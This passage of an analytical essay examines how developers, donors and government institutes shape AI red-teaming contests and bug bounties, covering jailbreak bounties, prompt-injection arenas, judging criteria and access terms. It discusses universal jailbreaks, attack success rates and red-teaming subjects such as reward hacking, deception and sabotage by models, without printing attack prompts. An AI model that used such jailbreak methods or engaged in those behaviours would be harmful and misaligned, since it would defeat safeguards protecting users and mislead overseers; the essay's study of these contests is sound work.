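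Finally, donors may gain influence over the organiser in return. The semifinal rules give some reason for concern, because one of their stated goals was to find out what was possible with the donors' models. DARPA's guide presents the ban on custom models as part of an aim shared by the organisers and the companies. Google wrote that its experts would be able to "help develop the baseline for evaluating participants", although DARPA credits only Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation with advising the organisers.

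On the other hand, DARPA also said the ban was meant to ensure that all teams had the same computing resources. It lifted the ban for the final, which a donor trying to protect its position would not have wanted. The donors also had little financial leverage, because their gifts for the final were worth about 4% of the contest's total prize money and DARPA could have bought the credits itself. If the federal prize statute applied, it also barred DARPA from giving donors special consideration in return.

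### How far the safeguards go

Having several donors protected the teams' freedom to choose. The three developers gave the same amount, yet teams spent about twelve times as much on Anthropic's models as on Google's in the scored round. If the gifts had determined which models teams used, the shares would have been much closer. But competition between donors does not help open-weight models, whose absence suited all three companies. Zhang and colleagues propose a separate track for open models in future contests, partly because these models are cheaper and easier to adapt.

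DARPA's control of the scoring was probably the strongest safeguard. Teams earned points for crashes and working patches, regardless of which model produced them. No donor had its own team in the final. A biased choice of problems could still have favoured systems built on the donors' models, and Trail of Bits raised this possibility before the semifinal.

Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) warned that the organisers seemed to be planning to reuse publicly known flaws. Commercial models would probably have been trained on descriptions of these flaws, which would give an unfair advantage to systems that relied on those models. DARPA's later semifinal rules limited such flaws to less than a third of those it planted. For the final, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand to avoid this problem, though they took inspiration from old ones. Whether or not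 the warning prompted these changes, they worked against the donors' interests.

As a third safeguard, every finalist had to release its system as open-source software. Four did so on the day DARPA announced the results. Anyone can therefore inspect the code, adapt it or connect it to a different model, so no donor could keep the benefits of the contest to itself. However, running the software still costs money if it uses a paid model. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the finalists designed their systems for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per program, while many open-source developers need something that runs cheaply on a single machine.

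### Donors as competitors

By 2026, some of the donors were offering products that competed with the contest's tools. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI had launched something similar. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists' open-source systems were much cheaper to run. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told the outlet that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a search with Claude and find only minor bugs.

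Brunson's firm makes one of the cheaper tools, so he isn't a neutral judge of the price, and Cybersecurity Dive doesn't compare the tools on the same code. The contest also used models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues describe a jump in what models could do by early 2026. They expect the finalists' methods to complement the newer models, and think better models will allow simpler systems. A finalist's tool may then be a cheaper way to use a donor's model as well as a rival to the donor's own product.

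DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for contest finalists that used their systems on important real-world software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and received $830,000. Theori now sells a commercial version of its system, while Trail of Bits has concentrated on open-source work. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take an interest, and Theori had signed fewer than five.

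The donors helped pay for the development of free tools that could now take business from them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they captured the contest. They may still have gained overall, since the tools create demand for their models and the gifts cost them little. Cybersecurity Dive doesn't suggest that Anthropic or OpenAI built their own products with data from the contest, and both had many other reasons to work on security.

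### When one company fills every role

In its Nova AI Challenge (2025), Amazon supplied the model, funded the university teams and ran the tournament, roles that the AI Cyber Challenge had divided among different organizations. No rival donor offered the teams an alternative model, and no public agency oversaw the scoring. Publishing the teams' work would help outsiders check it, but Amazon would still choose the questions.

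Amazon had run university contests before, and the first Alexa Prize shows that such a company can hope to build relationships with developers this way. The teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant, so it wasn't a safety contest. *Conversational AI* (2018) describes the participating students and staff as "key customers" whom Amazon treated as developer partners. In 2017, Amazon invited them to its Seattle headquarters for individual consultations and 14 technical sessions, and held social events so that they could get to know Alexa employees professionally.

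Students gain skills and perhaps jobs from this kind of contact. The company also gains more than the research, because a graduate who has spent a year on its systems is more likely to use them later or to work there. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a team that disliked one donor's model could switch to another's and keep its prize money. A university team whose funding, model and tournament all come from Amazon has much less freedom to switch, and more reason to be careful about publishing results that Amazon won't like.

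## Access terms and whom they favour

Access terms, the conditions developers set for testing their models, can favour established developers by giving them data or practice that smaller rivals can't get. They can also favour testers a developer already trusts by making it hard for newcomers to join. Sometimes one term does both. If a developer admits only people it knows and keeps their findings secret, those testers face less competition, and rival developers don't learn what the testers found.

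### OpenAI's Bio Bug Bounty

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to break its developer's rules, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole set of forbidden questions. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got a model to answer all ten test questions on biological and chemical risks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward in April 2026 but cut the number of questions to five.

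On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become "an ongoing private program" for GPT-5.6 and later models, and raised the top reward to $50,000. NDTV called the programme permanent, which is slightly stronger than "ongoing".

Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. In the earlier rounds, OpenAI also invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". Everyone it accepts signs a non-disclosure agreement, which in April covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

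The list gave its members a head start. OpenAI accepted applicants on a rolling basis, so someone accepted in June could have been competing with people who had started in April for a reward that only the first winner would get. In its July announcement, OpenAI didn't mention a requirement to be first, or say how many people had applied, how many it had accepted or whether anyone had won.

### What the security case justifies

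OpenAI has good reasons to restrict this bounty. A working jailbreak of a biological safeguard and the answers it produces are both dangerous. If someone published the jailbreak, anyone could use it until OpenAI fixed the flaw, and it might work on other companies' models too. Vetting also helps OpenAI tell researchers from people who want the answers for themselves, since both would submit the same alarming questions. The worst possible harm is severe enough to justify turning away some honest testers.

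These reasons support checking applicants and keeping prompts and answers secret. They give weaker support for indefinite secrecy, and OpenAI's July announcement gave no end date. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Software security researchers usually wait about 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing it. That wait may be too short for a biological jailbreak, because someone could adapt an old method and the answers stay dangerous after the fix.

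I don't see how security justifies hiding whether anyone succeeded, how many people tried or how long it took. These facts would give an attacker little help, and the public needs them to judge the safeguard. But an NDA that covers all findings seems to stop testers from revealing even that they succeeded. Security also doesn't explain why an applicant's affiliation should count, except as a quick identity check.

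The table compares OpenAI's terms with those of four other developers. It draws on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on safety. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the information on OpenAI's reward comes from the July announcement.

| Developer | Who may take part | What it pays for | Top reward | What participants may publish |
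|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (bio bounty) | People it accepts or invites | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | Nothing about their prompts, answers or findings |
| Anthropic | Members of a private programme | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions; security flaws | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they are in it |
| Google | Anyone outside sanctioned places | AI flaws and abuse issues in its products | $20,000 | Findings, at a time they choose, with notice to Google |
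| Meta | Anyone | Privacy and security flaws | $30,000 | Findings, once Meta has had reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | Users of the bounty platform HackerOne | Security flaws, but not model behaviour | $20,000 | Findings, once xAI has closed the report |

The two developers that pay for biological jailbreaks have the strictest terms, which is consistent with the security argument for restricting access. OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety and abuse risks. Meta's and xAI's programmes are easier to enter, but they exclude most of the behaviour that a safety contest would test. The institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

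### Terms for testers before release

Developers also give selected organisations access to models before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, which relies partly on the companies' own survey answers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all limited these testers' usage, though less strictly than ordinary customers'.

Limits matter because finding a flaw often takes many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

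chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the chance of at least one success is 39% over 100 attempts and 99% over 1,000. Real attackers learn as they go, so their attempts aren't independent, but a tester allowed ten times as many attempts can still find flaws that an equally skilled outsider would miss. Limiting the public's attempts slows down malicious users as well as honest ones. For vetted testers, the more likely reason for a cap is the cost of computing power.

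It also matters which version of the model testers get. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters. This let testers find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Someone using the public product often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

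OpenAI's testers may publish freely about a model after its release, but need approval to publish results from before then. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say on what their own reports include from the testers' work. Both pay testers and say that payment doesn't depend on the results. A tester who hopes to be invited back may still prefer not to embarrass the developer.

The same few organisations have worked with several developers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and SecureBio and Irregular worked with OpenAI and Meta. Few organisations have the right skills, so this isn't necessarily favouritism.

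### Gray Swan's public and private arenas

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the company's public Arena is "guardrailed", or has safeguards. These safeguards do not always include external filters, which some developers switched off for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where the models sometimes have no guardrails and the participants are vetted and have signed NDAs.

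Security is a strong reason to keep an arena private when the model has no guardrails, because it might answer any dangerous question. It is a weaker reason when the model has the same safeguards as the public version, although the developer may still want to keep an unreleased product secret.

Private work may also help testers in public contests. They get paid practice and learn which attacks work, and they keep that knowledge even if an NDA stops them from sharing it. Gray Swan does offer newcomers a way in, through beginners' challenges and invitations to paid work for top performers. The best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a form asking for affiliation and experience might well have screened out.

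### Who got the attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A contest's attacks remain useful long after the prizes are awarded. Partner developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and UK AISI and CAISI received everything. Dziemian and colleagues gave the public only the test kit, which doesn't include the contest's attacks, and a separate set of 95 successful attacks on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

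A partner such as Anthropic can rerun the attacks on its next model, train the model to resist them and check whether the training worked. The roughly 60 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 are especially valuable because they beat the most resistant model. Anthropic can also study the much larger number that worked on open-weight models. It doesn't get the attacks on OpenAI's models, so partners can't use the data to find one another's weaknesses. But every partner receives the attacks on open-weight models, so the developers of those models don't have this protection.

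A developer outside the contest, such as Mistral, can run its own model through the 41 scenarios in the kit, but has to find people to write new attacks. The 95 public attacks won't help much, because the organisers chose ones that had failed on every closed model. Mistral could ask Gray Swan to test its model on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks, which would give it a score but perhaps not the attacks it would need for training. It could also pay for its own contest. The Arena's prize pool was only $40,000, though attracting 464 participants and running the platform would add to the cost.

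An academic gets the same public material. With the kit and Qwen's published weights, they can rerun the 95 attacks, study why they work and test a new defence against them. They can't check the ranking of the 13 models. They also can't properly study one of the paper's main findings, that many attacks carry over from one model to another, because the public attacks are ones that didn't carry over to closed models.

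Publishing attacks that still work on widely used products would be reckless, so some unequal access is hard to avoid. But the case for secrecy weakens as developers retire the models, and it never justified denying vetted academics the data that companies receive. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios. Partners would then enter each round having practised on the last round's attacks. That would make comparisons with newcomers less fair, but it could make the partners' models safer, which is the purpose of the contest.

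### Unequal access on Chatbot Arena

There are some measurements of what unequal access can be worth from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. It isn't a safety contest. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores:

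chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues combined records of about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They also sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under hidden names. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10. They found no private tests by academic labs.

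LMArena published scores only for models that developers released. A developer could therefore test many versions and release the one with the highest score. Part of that version's lead would be luck, because every score contains random error. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

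LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a developer that can keep the higher score still benefits from the error. LMArena's stronger argument is that the advantage shrinks as new people vote after release. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to less than 52%.

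Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena also pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The simulation is good evidence that private testing raises scores, but not of the size of the increase.

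The paper also looks at who received users' prompts. A developer that served its own model saw every prompt sent to it, while one whose model ran on another company's servers often had to ask for a 20% share. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% given in the paper. The two figures differ mostly because the paper's covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones gives 38.6%.

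To measure how much the data helped, researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. When 70% of the training examples came from Chatbot Arena, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the live ranking. I think this is right, though I would be surprised if such data gave no advantage on the live ranking.

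Both sides had interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers, including the first author, worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the ranking. LMArena needs developers to keep submitting models. It said any developer could run private tests if there was capacity, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. This would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't make access to data more equal.

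A safety contest could have the same problem if a developer tested several versions of a model in a private arena and entered the most resistant one in the public contest. That version's attack success rate would depend partly on luck, especially if the private test was small.

### Safe harbours for outside researchers

A researcher outside these programmes can still test a public model, but doing so may break the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't easily check these cases. The team also described a strong impression among colleagues that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to get into its programmes, but acknowledged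 that their informal sample was skewed.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and to reinstate any it has wrongly suspended. Researchers need both, because protection from a lawsuit is little use to someone who has lost access to the model. Longpre and colleagues also wanted independent bodies such as universities to help decide who gets access, so that developers couldn't favour friendly researchers.

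One objection to a safe harbour is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person had done, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works well for most flaws but is less convincing for biological jailbreaks, because the review would come after the model had already given a dangerous answer. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also supported the idea.

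Developers had adopted only parts of the 2024 proposal by 2026. OpenAI had extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft, but Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. At that time, Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbour for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from restrictive terms of service and promises not to take legal action over it. The exemption removes one ground for suspending an account, but the statement includes no appeals process. Copying a system to create a competing product may not count as good faith. This limit is reasonable, though a small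 rival might be unsure how much testing it allows.

HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no developer that had adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network and how much work to give them, as little as five to ten hours a year for some. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish flaws and asked only to coordinate the timing.

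*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that developers could publish explicit permission to test their models and promise not to retaliate against people who report flaws, which they can do without waiting for a law. Yet in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. A public contest partly solves this problem because the developers have agreed to the attacks, but that permission presumably ends with the contest.

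## Writing the criteria and judging the entries

A contest's criteria define what counts as a failure and how much each failure is worth, and judges apply those criteria to the submissions. A developer can influence the result at either stage. If it defines failure narrowly, even a fair judge will report few failures. Judges supplied by the developer can also reject doubtful cases under a definition that looks reasonable.

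A conflict of interest can do more harm when judges have more discretion. Scoring entries with a program allows the least discretion, using a language model allows more, and using an expert panel allows the most.

### From automatic checks to expert panels

A programmatic check looks for a specific event, such as a crash or an email sent to the attacker's address, and gives the same result every time. No one can skew the result in a particular case, but it still depends on which event someone chose to check for. If the check covers only outgoing emails, an agent that reveals a password in the chat will pass.

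Whoever sets up a test also chooses its conditions, including the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A model might score 60% with the organiser's standard harness but 90% with one that uses the model developer's own system for managing context, the information available to the model at each step.

Both scores would be valid. The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, while the other harness may be closer to what the developer's customers get. But a developer that could choose the harness for a public ranking would gain 30 points even if every answer were judged correctly.

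Organisers use a language model as judge when success depends on what an answer contains, such as whether it is detailed enough to be dangerous. The model applies the same instructions to every entry, but people choose the model, write the instructions and set the threshold for success. A mistake in the instructions can affect thousands of rulings. If organisers publish the instructions and the entries, outsiders can at least rerun the judge.

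An expert panel suits an open-ended contest because experts can recognise a serious flaw that no one thought to write a check for. But it's hard to tell a biased score from an honest difference of opinion.

### How instructions affect what attackers find

Participants read the criteria to decide what to try, so criteria can change a result before any judge sees an entry. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. Some instructions did not define what counted as harmful, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

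The researchers then tested whether such differences matter. They took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, UK AISI and the Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker, its method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

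Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm, and more often when they gave examples. Very general or very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successes than descriptions in between. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both the attacker and the target.

An organiser could therefore lower the attack success rate through its wording, perhaps without meaning to. Organisers still have good reason to define harm clearly, since judges need a clear definition to be consistent. The experiment also used AI attackers, and people competing for money may take less notice of how the organiser phrases the task. The definitions and examples came with the five original sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets may explain part of the effect. Feffer and colleagues, four of whom work at Google, conclude that organisers should publish their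 instructions because nobody can interpret the results without them.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

OpenAI had more roles in this contest than any developer had in the other four compared at the start. It owned the target, chose the subjects, offered $500,000 in prizes and supplied several of the judges. It announced the challenge on August 5, 2025, the day it released the model.

Most of the subjects were ways a model might work against its users or developers. Infosecurity Magazine lists reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task, along with deception, hidden motivations, sabotage, misuse of tools and removal of data. Critics questioned this choice, but it gave participants a fairly wide range of subjects.

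Teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter and could each enter once, according to the news site Turkmenportal (2025). An entry could describe up to five flaws, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. The panel's criteria included the severity of the harm, its breadth, the novelty of the flaw and its reproducibility. Ten teams would each receive $50,000.

Reports of the turnout probably count different things. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German machine-learning centre about one of its members, gives over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, also gives more than 600 submissions. Holistic AI, a company whose team was among the ten winners, gives more than 600 research teams. Teams had at most five people, so 600 entries would involve no more than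 3,000 people. Many of the 5,900 must have signed up without submitting anything.

The timetable allowed 16 days for judging. If 600 entries had each contained five flaws, the panel would have had 3,000 flaws to assess, or nearly 190 a day. Most entries may have contained fewer, and someone may have screened them before the panel saw them, though none of these accounts describes a screening stage. If there was one, the screeners may have had more influence than the judges, because they would have decided which entries the judges saw.

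The judges had the least discretion when scoring reproducibility, because anyone can repeat an attack on an open-weight model. They had much more when scoring severity, because two experts might easily disagree about how bad it is for a model to lie about having finished a task.

Novelty was a particular problem because OpenAI knew best which flaws it had already found. Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that it was unclear which flaws OpenAI considered known. An OpenAI judge might in good faith give a flaw a lower score because colleagues had found it months earlier, and the team that submitted it would have no way to check.

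OpenAI had good reasons to want entrants to find serious flaws. It paid $500,000 for more than 600 reports, or about $830 each. It could not recall the model from people who had already downloaded it, so if it played down a flaw, users would remain exposed and someone else might find it. But the contest was part of a product launch, and news of a severe flaw could have spoiled the publicity.

The prize rules limited what a biased panel could achieve. OpenAI had promised a fixed sum, so rejecting flaws wouldn't save it money. The contest also had no pass mark, so OpenAI couldn't announce that its model had passed. The panel could still choose which flaws received attention. For example, it could favor a clever flaw with few consequences over an obvious one that affected many users, and defend that choice by citing the novelty criterion.

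A rival developer's judge would usually have the opposite interest to OpenAI's, except when the flaw probably exists in the rival's own models too.

The published accounts don't include the number of judges who worked for OpenAI or how the panel combined the judges' scores. If five judges each gave a mark out of ten and the panel took the average, one judge who marked an entry two points too low would reduce its average by 0.4 points. With more than 600 entries competing for ten prizes, several could easily have been within 0.4 points of tenth place.

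The team that MCML congratulated finished in the top 20 with a report on systemic weaknesses in safety mechanisms that rely on a model's reasoning, which is a little evidence that the panel didn't avoid uncomfortable findings. But MCML, Holistic AI and Durner, who presented his entry at the closing workshop, all had reason to be pleased with the judging, and Holistic AI used its prize to advertise its software. A team that thought the panel had wrongly rejected its work would be a better source on whether the judging was fair.

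The model's weights are public, and Durner links to another team's report on Kaggle, so outsiders could repeat attacks from the published entries and score them again. They would learn less about what OpenAI did afterwards. Weedon wanted the company to publish how it decided which findings to act on, and whether the findings led to changes or only to documentation.

### Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers

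Anthropic kept even more control over a public test in February 2025. It set the questions, defined success, judged the attempts and paid the winners. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' messages and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

According to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic had first run a private bounty. In two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as one that produced detailed answers to all ten.

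The public test ran from February 3 to 10 and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who tried and failed. The test began without a prize, but on February 5 Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

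Anthropic had more than publicity at stake. Its policy at the time allowed it to release more dangerous models only if safeguards kept the risks acceptable, and it hoped the classifiers would do this for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A bad result could have delayed a release. But Anthropic also had a strong reason to find flaws early, because any that the test missed might have reappeared in a much more capable product.

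The number of participants who broke the system depends on the criterion. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did in the last two days. Anthropic ruled that one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to change the method substantially for some questions. The other two had detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic decided their methods didn't meet its guidelines for a universal jailbreak.

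| Criterion | Participants who met it |
|---|---|
| Passed at least seven questions | 6 |
| Passed all eight questions | 4 |
| Passed all eight with a universal or borderline-universal jailbreak | 2 |
| Passed all eight with a clearly universal jailbreak | 1 |

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had already objected to this criterion in the private bounty, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the defence. But Anthropic's researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, were most worried about universal jailbreaks because these could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes. This is a good reason to pay the most for universal jailbreaks, but a weaker one for treating everything else as a failure by the attacker, since someone with scientific training might need only one or two answers.

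The number of questions also affects how hard the criterion is to meet. If a jailbreak works on each question with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that it works on all k questions = pᵏ

A jailbreak that works on 80% of questions would get through every question on a five-question test about 33% of the time, an eight-question test 17% of the time and a ten-question test 11% of the time. These figures treat the questions as independent. The true differences are probably smaller, because a method that gets past a filter once will often do so again. A developer can therefore make a universal jailbreak less likely by adding questions, without improving its defence. OpenAI made one more likely when it cut its biological bounty from ten questions to five.

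Anthropic's public statements have continued to rely on the distinction between universal and partial jailbreaks. On February 9, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). In June 2026, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its newer model, Claude Mythos. The company described a jailbreak that had drawn a response from the US government as potentially narrow. Both statements may be accurate, but readers who don't know the definition could easily take them to mean that the safeguards held.

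In the public test, Claude did the initial judging by comparing each answer with one from an internal Anthropic model that had no safeguards, to see whether the two shared enough detail. Participants couldn't reproduce the comparison because only Anthropic had that model.

This judge made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the judge would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected users tried again. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, which was sensible because an error there could have denied them a prize.

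The private bounty had the opposite problem. VentureBeat reported that most attackers had exploited the grading instead of defeating the safeguards, and that Anthropic's researchers thought the evaluation was the weakest part of the system. A lenient grader makes a defence look worse than it is. Anthropic would therefore have had reason to tighten the grading afterwards even if it cared only about accuracy, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was correcting an error or favouring itself.

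Participants disputed parts of the public test. On the first day, VentureBeat described a reported interface bug that let people advance without a real jailbreak, including a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. In a summary of a later interview, Latent Space lists his complaints as interface bugs, failures by the judge and "goalpost moving", along with a demand that the data be open source. He didn't compete for the $30,000 in prizes.

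Anthropic's own report of errors by the judge supports some of these complaints. The claim about moving goalposts is harder to assess. Anthropic changed the prizes during the test, but in the participants' favour, and it says it did not change the classifiers at any point in the week. It also says its rulings followed the contest guidelines, but it interpreted those guidelines itself, so a participant who disagreed had no independent judge to turn to.

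The dispute about data matters because outsiders can't check a ruling without seeing the attack and the model's answer. Anthropic published totals and general descriptions of what worked, but not full records of the chats. Publishing everything would have been dangerous, given the subject. But an independent expert could have reviewed the four complete runs in private, so that the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic alone for whether there had been one universal jailbreak or four.

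Anthropic's standing bounty makes such checks even harder because its secrecy rules apply even after the company has fixed a flaw. Similarly, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows which reports the company has accepted in its public safety bounty, or why.

The payments in the public test are some evidence of good faith. Anthropic owed $30,000 under its rules but paid $55,000, because it chose to reward the other two people who had passed all eight levels. It also published the winners' names and the grader's error rates. But the extra $25,000 is little money for a company like Anthropic, and paying someone is easier than agreeing that they found the most serious kind of flaw.

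Anthropic gave two reasons why real attackers would find the task harder. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic could also watch for suspicious users in a real product and update its filters. Both points are fair, but real attackers have more than a week. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that the first classifiers had come close to preventing universal jailbreaks. It has since developed a new generation of classifiers, so the 2025 result doesn't measure its current defences.

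### Government judges in the agent challenge

A month after Anthropic's test, the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge divided the work differently. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, and automated judges made the first ruling on each attack. Participants who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to human experts. According to Gray Swan, UK AISI handled all manual appeals, so no developer had the final say on an attack on its own model.

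UK AISI's help in calibrating the automated judge probably mattered more than the appeals, because a calibration error could affect every model and participant, while an appeal usually corrects a single ruling. Experts typically calibrate a judge by comparing its rulings with their own on a sample of cases and adjusting its instructions until the two mostly agree. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, so humans could review only a tiny share.

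Appeals can also correct errors unevenly. A participant has reason to appeal when the judge wrongly rejects an attack, but not when it wrongly accepts one. The developers might have objected to wrongly accepted attacks, but they weren't participants, and Gray Swan describes no way for them to appeal. If most appeals concerned rejected attacks, the process would have raised the attack success rates slightly. This should affect all models roughly equally, so it matters more for the rates than for the ranking. Gray Swan's summary doesn't give the number of appeals or how many succeeded.

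The US institute's role was much smaller. Gray Swan announced it as a co-judge only during the last of the four waves, so it can't have shaped how participants understood the rules in the first three. It could, however, review earlier rulings.

UK AISI had no model in the contest and, as a government body, doesn't depend on developers for its budget. But its sponsorship would look well spent if participants found many flaws, and its staff helped write the paper on the results. The ten best participants also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, so the institute's experts may have ruled on appeals from people it would soon consider hiring. None of this gave the institute a reason to favour a particular developer.

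UK AISI's need for access to developers' models is more troublesome. In May 2025, just after the challenge, the institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on its policies, and did custom work to support the testing. Anthropic thanked the institute for attacking early versions of its classifiers. The institute can't do its most useful work on closed models without such access, which a developer could end at any time unless a law or contract prevented it.

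OpenAI also set the standard for that work, because the testers looked for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it. That is a reasonable way to test whether OpenAI's safeguards enforce its rules, but it wouldn't show whether the rules are strict enough. An institute that gets used to one developer's definitions may also apply them in contests where it is supposed to treat all developers alike.

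The developers also need UK AISI, because a favourable report from a government body is worth more than a company's own tests, and a developer that withdrew access over a critical finding would attract suspicion. UK AISI may therefore have more freedom to criticise developers than a small private tester that needs the same access but has no government backing.

Dependence on access probably matters little when an expert rules on a single attack. One of 62,000 successful attacks would hardly change a model's attack success rate, and a developer would be unlikely to end its relationship with the organisers over it. The pressure would be greater when the organisers decide what to publish. For example, developers kept seven models anonymous even though a government institute was a judge. Hiding the models' identities from the judges as well as the participants would have protected the rulings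 further, but Gray Swan doesn't say whether the experts who heard appeals knew which models were involved.

### Maskelyne and Harrison's clocks

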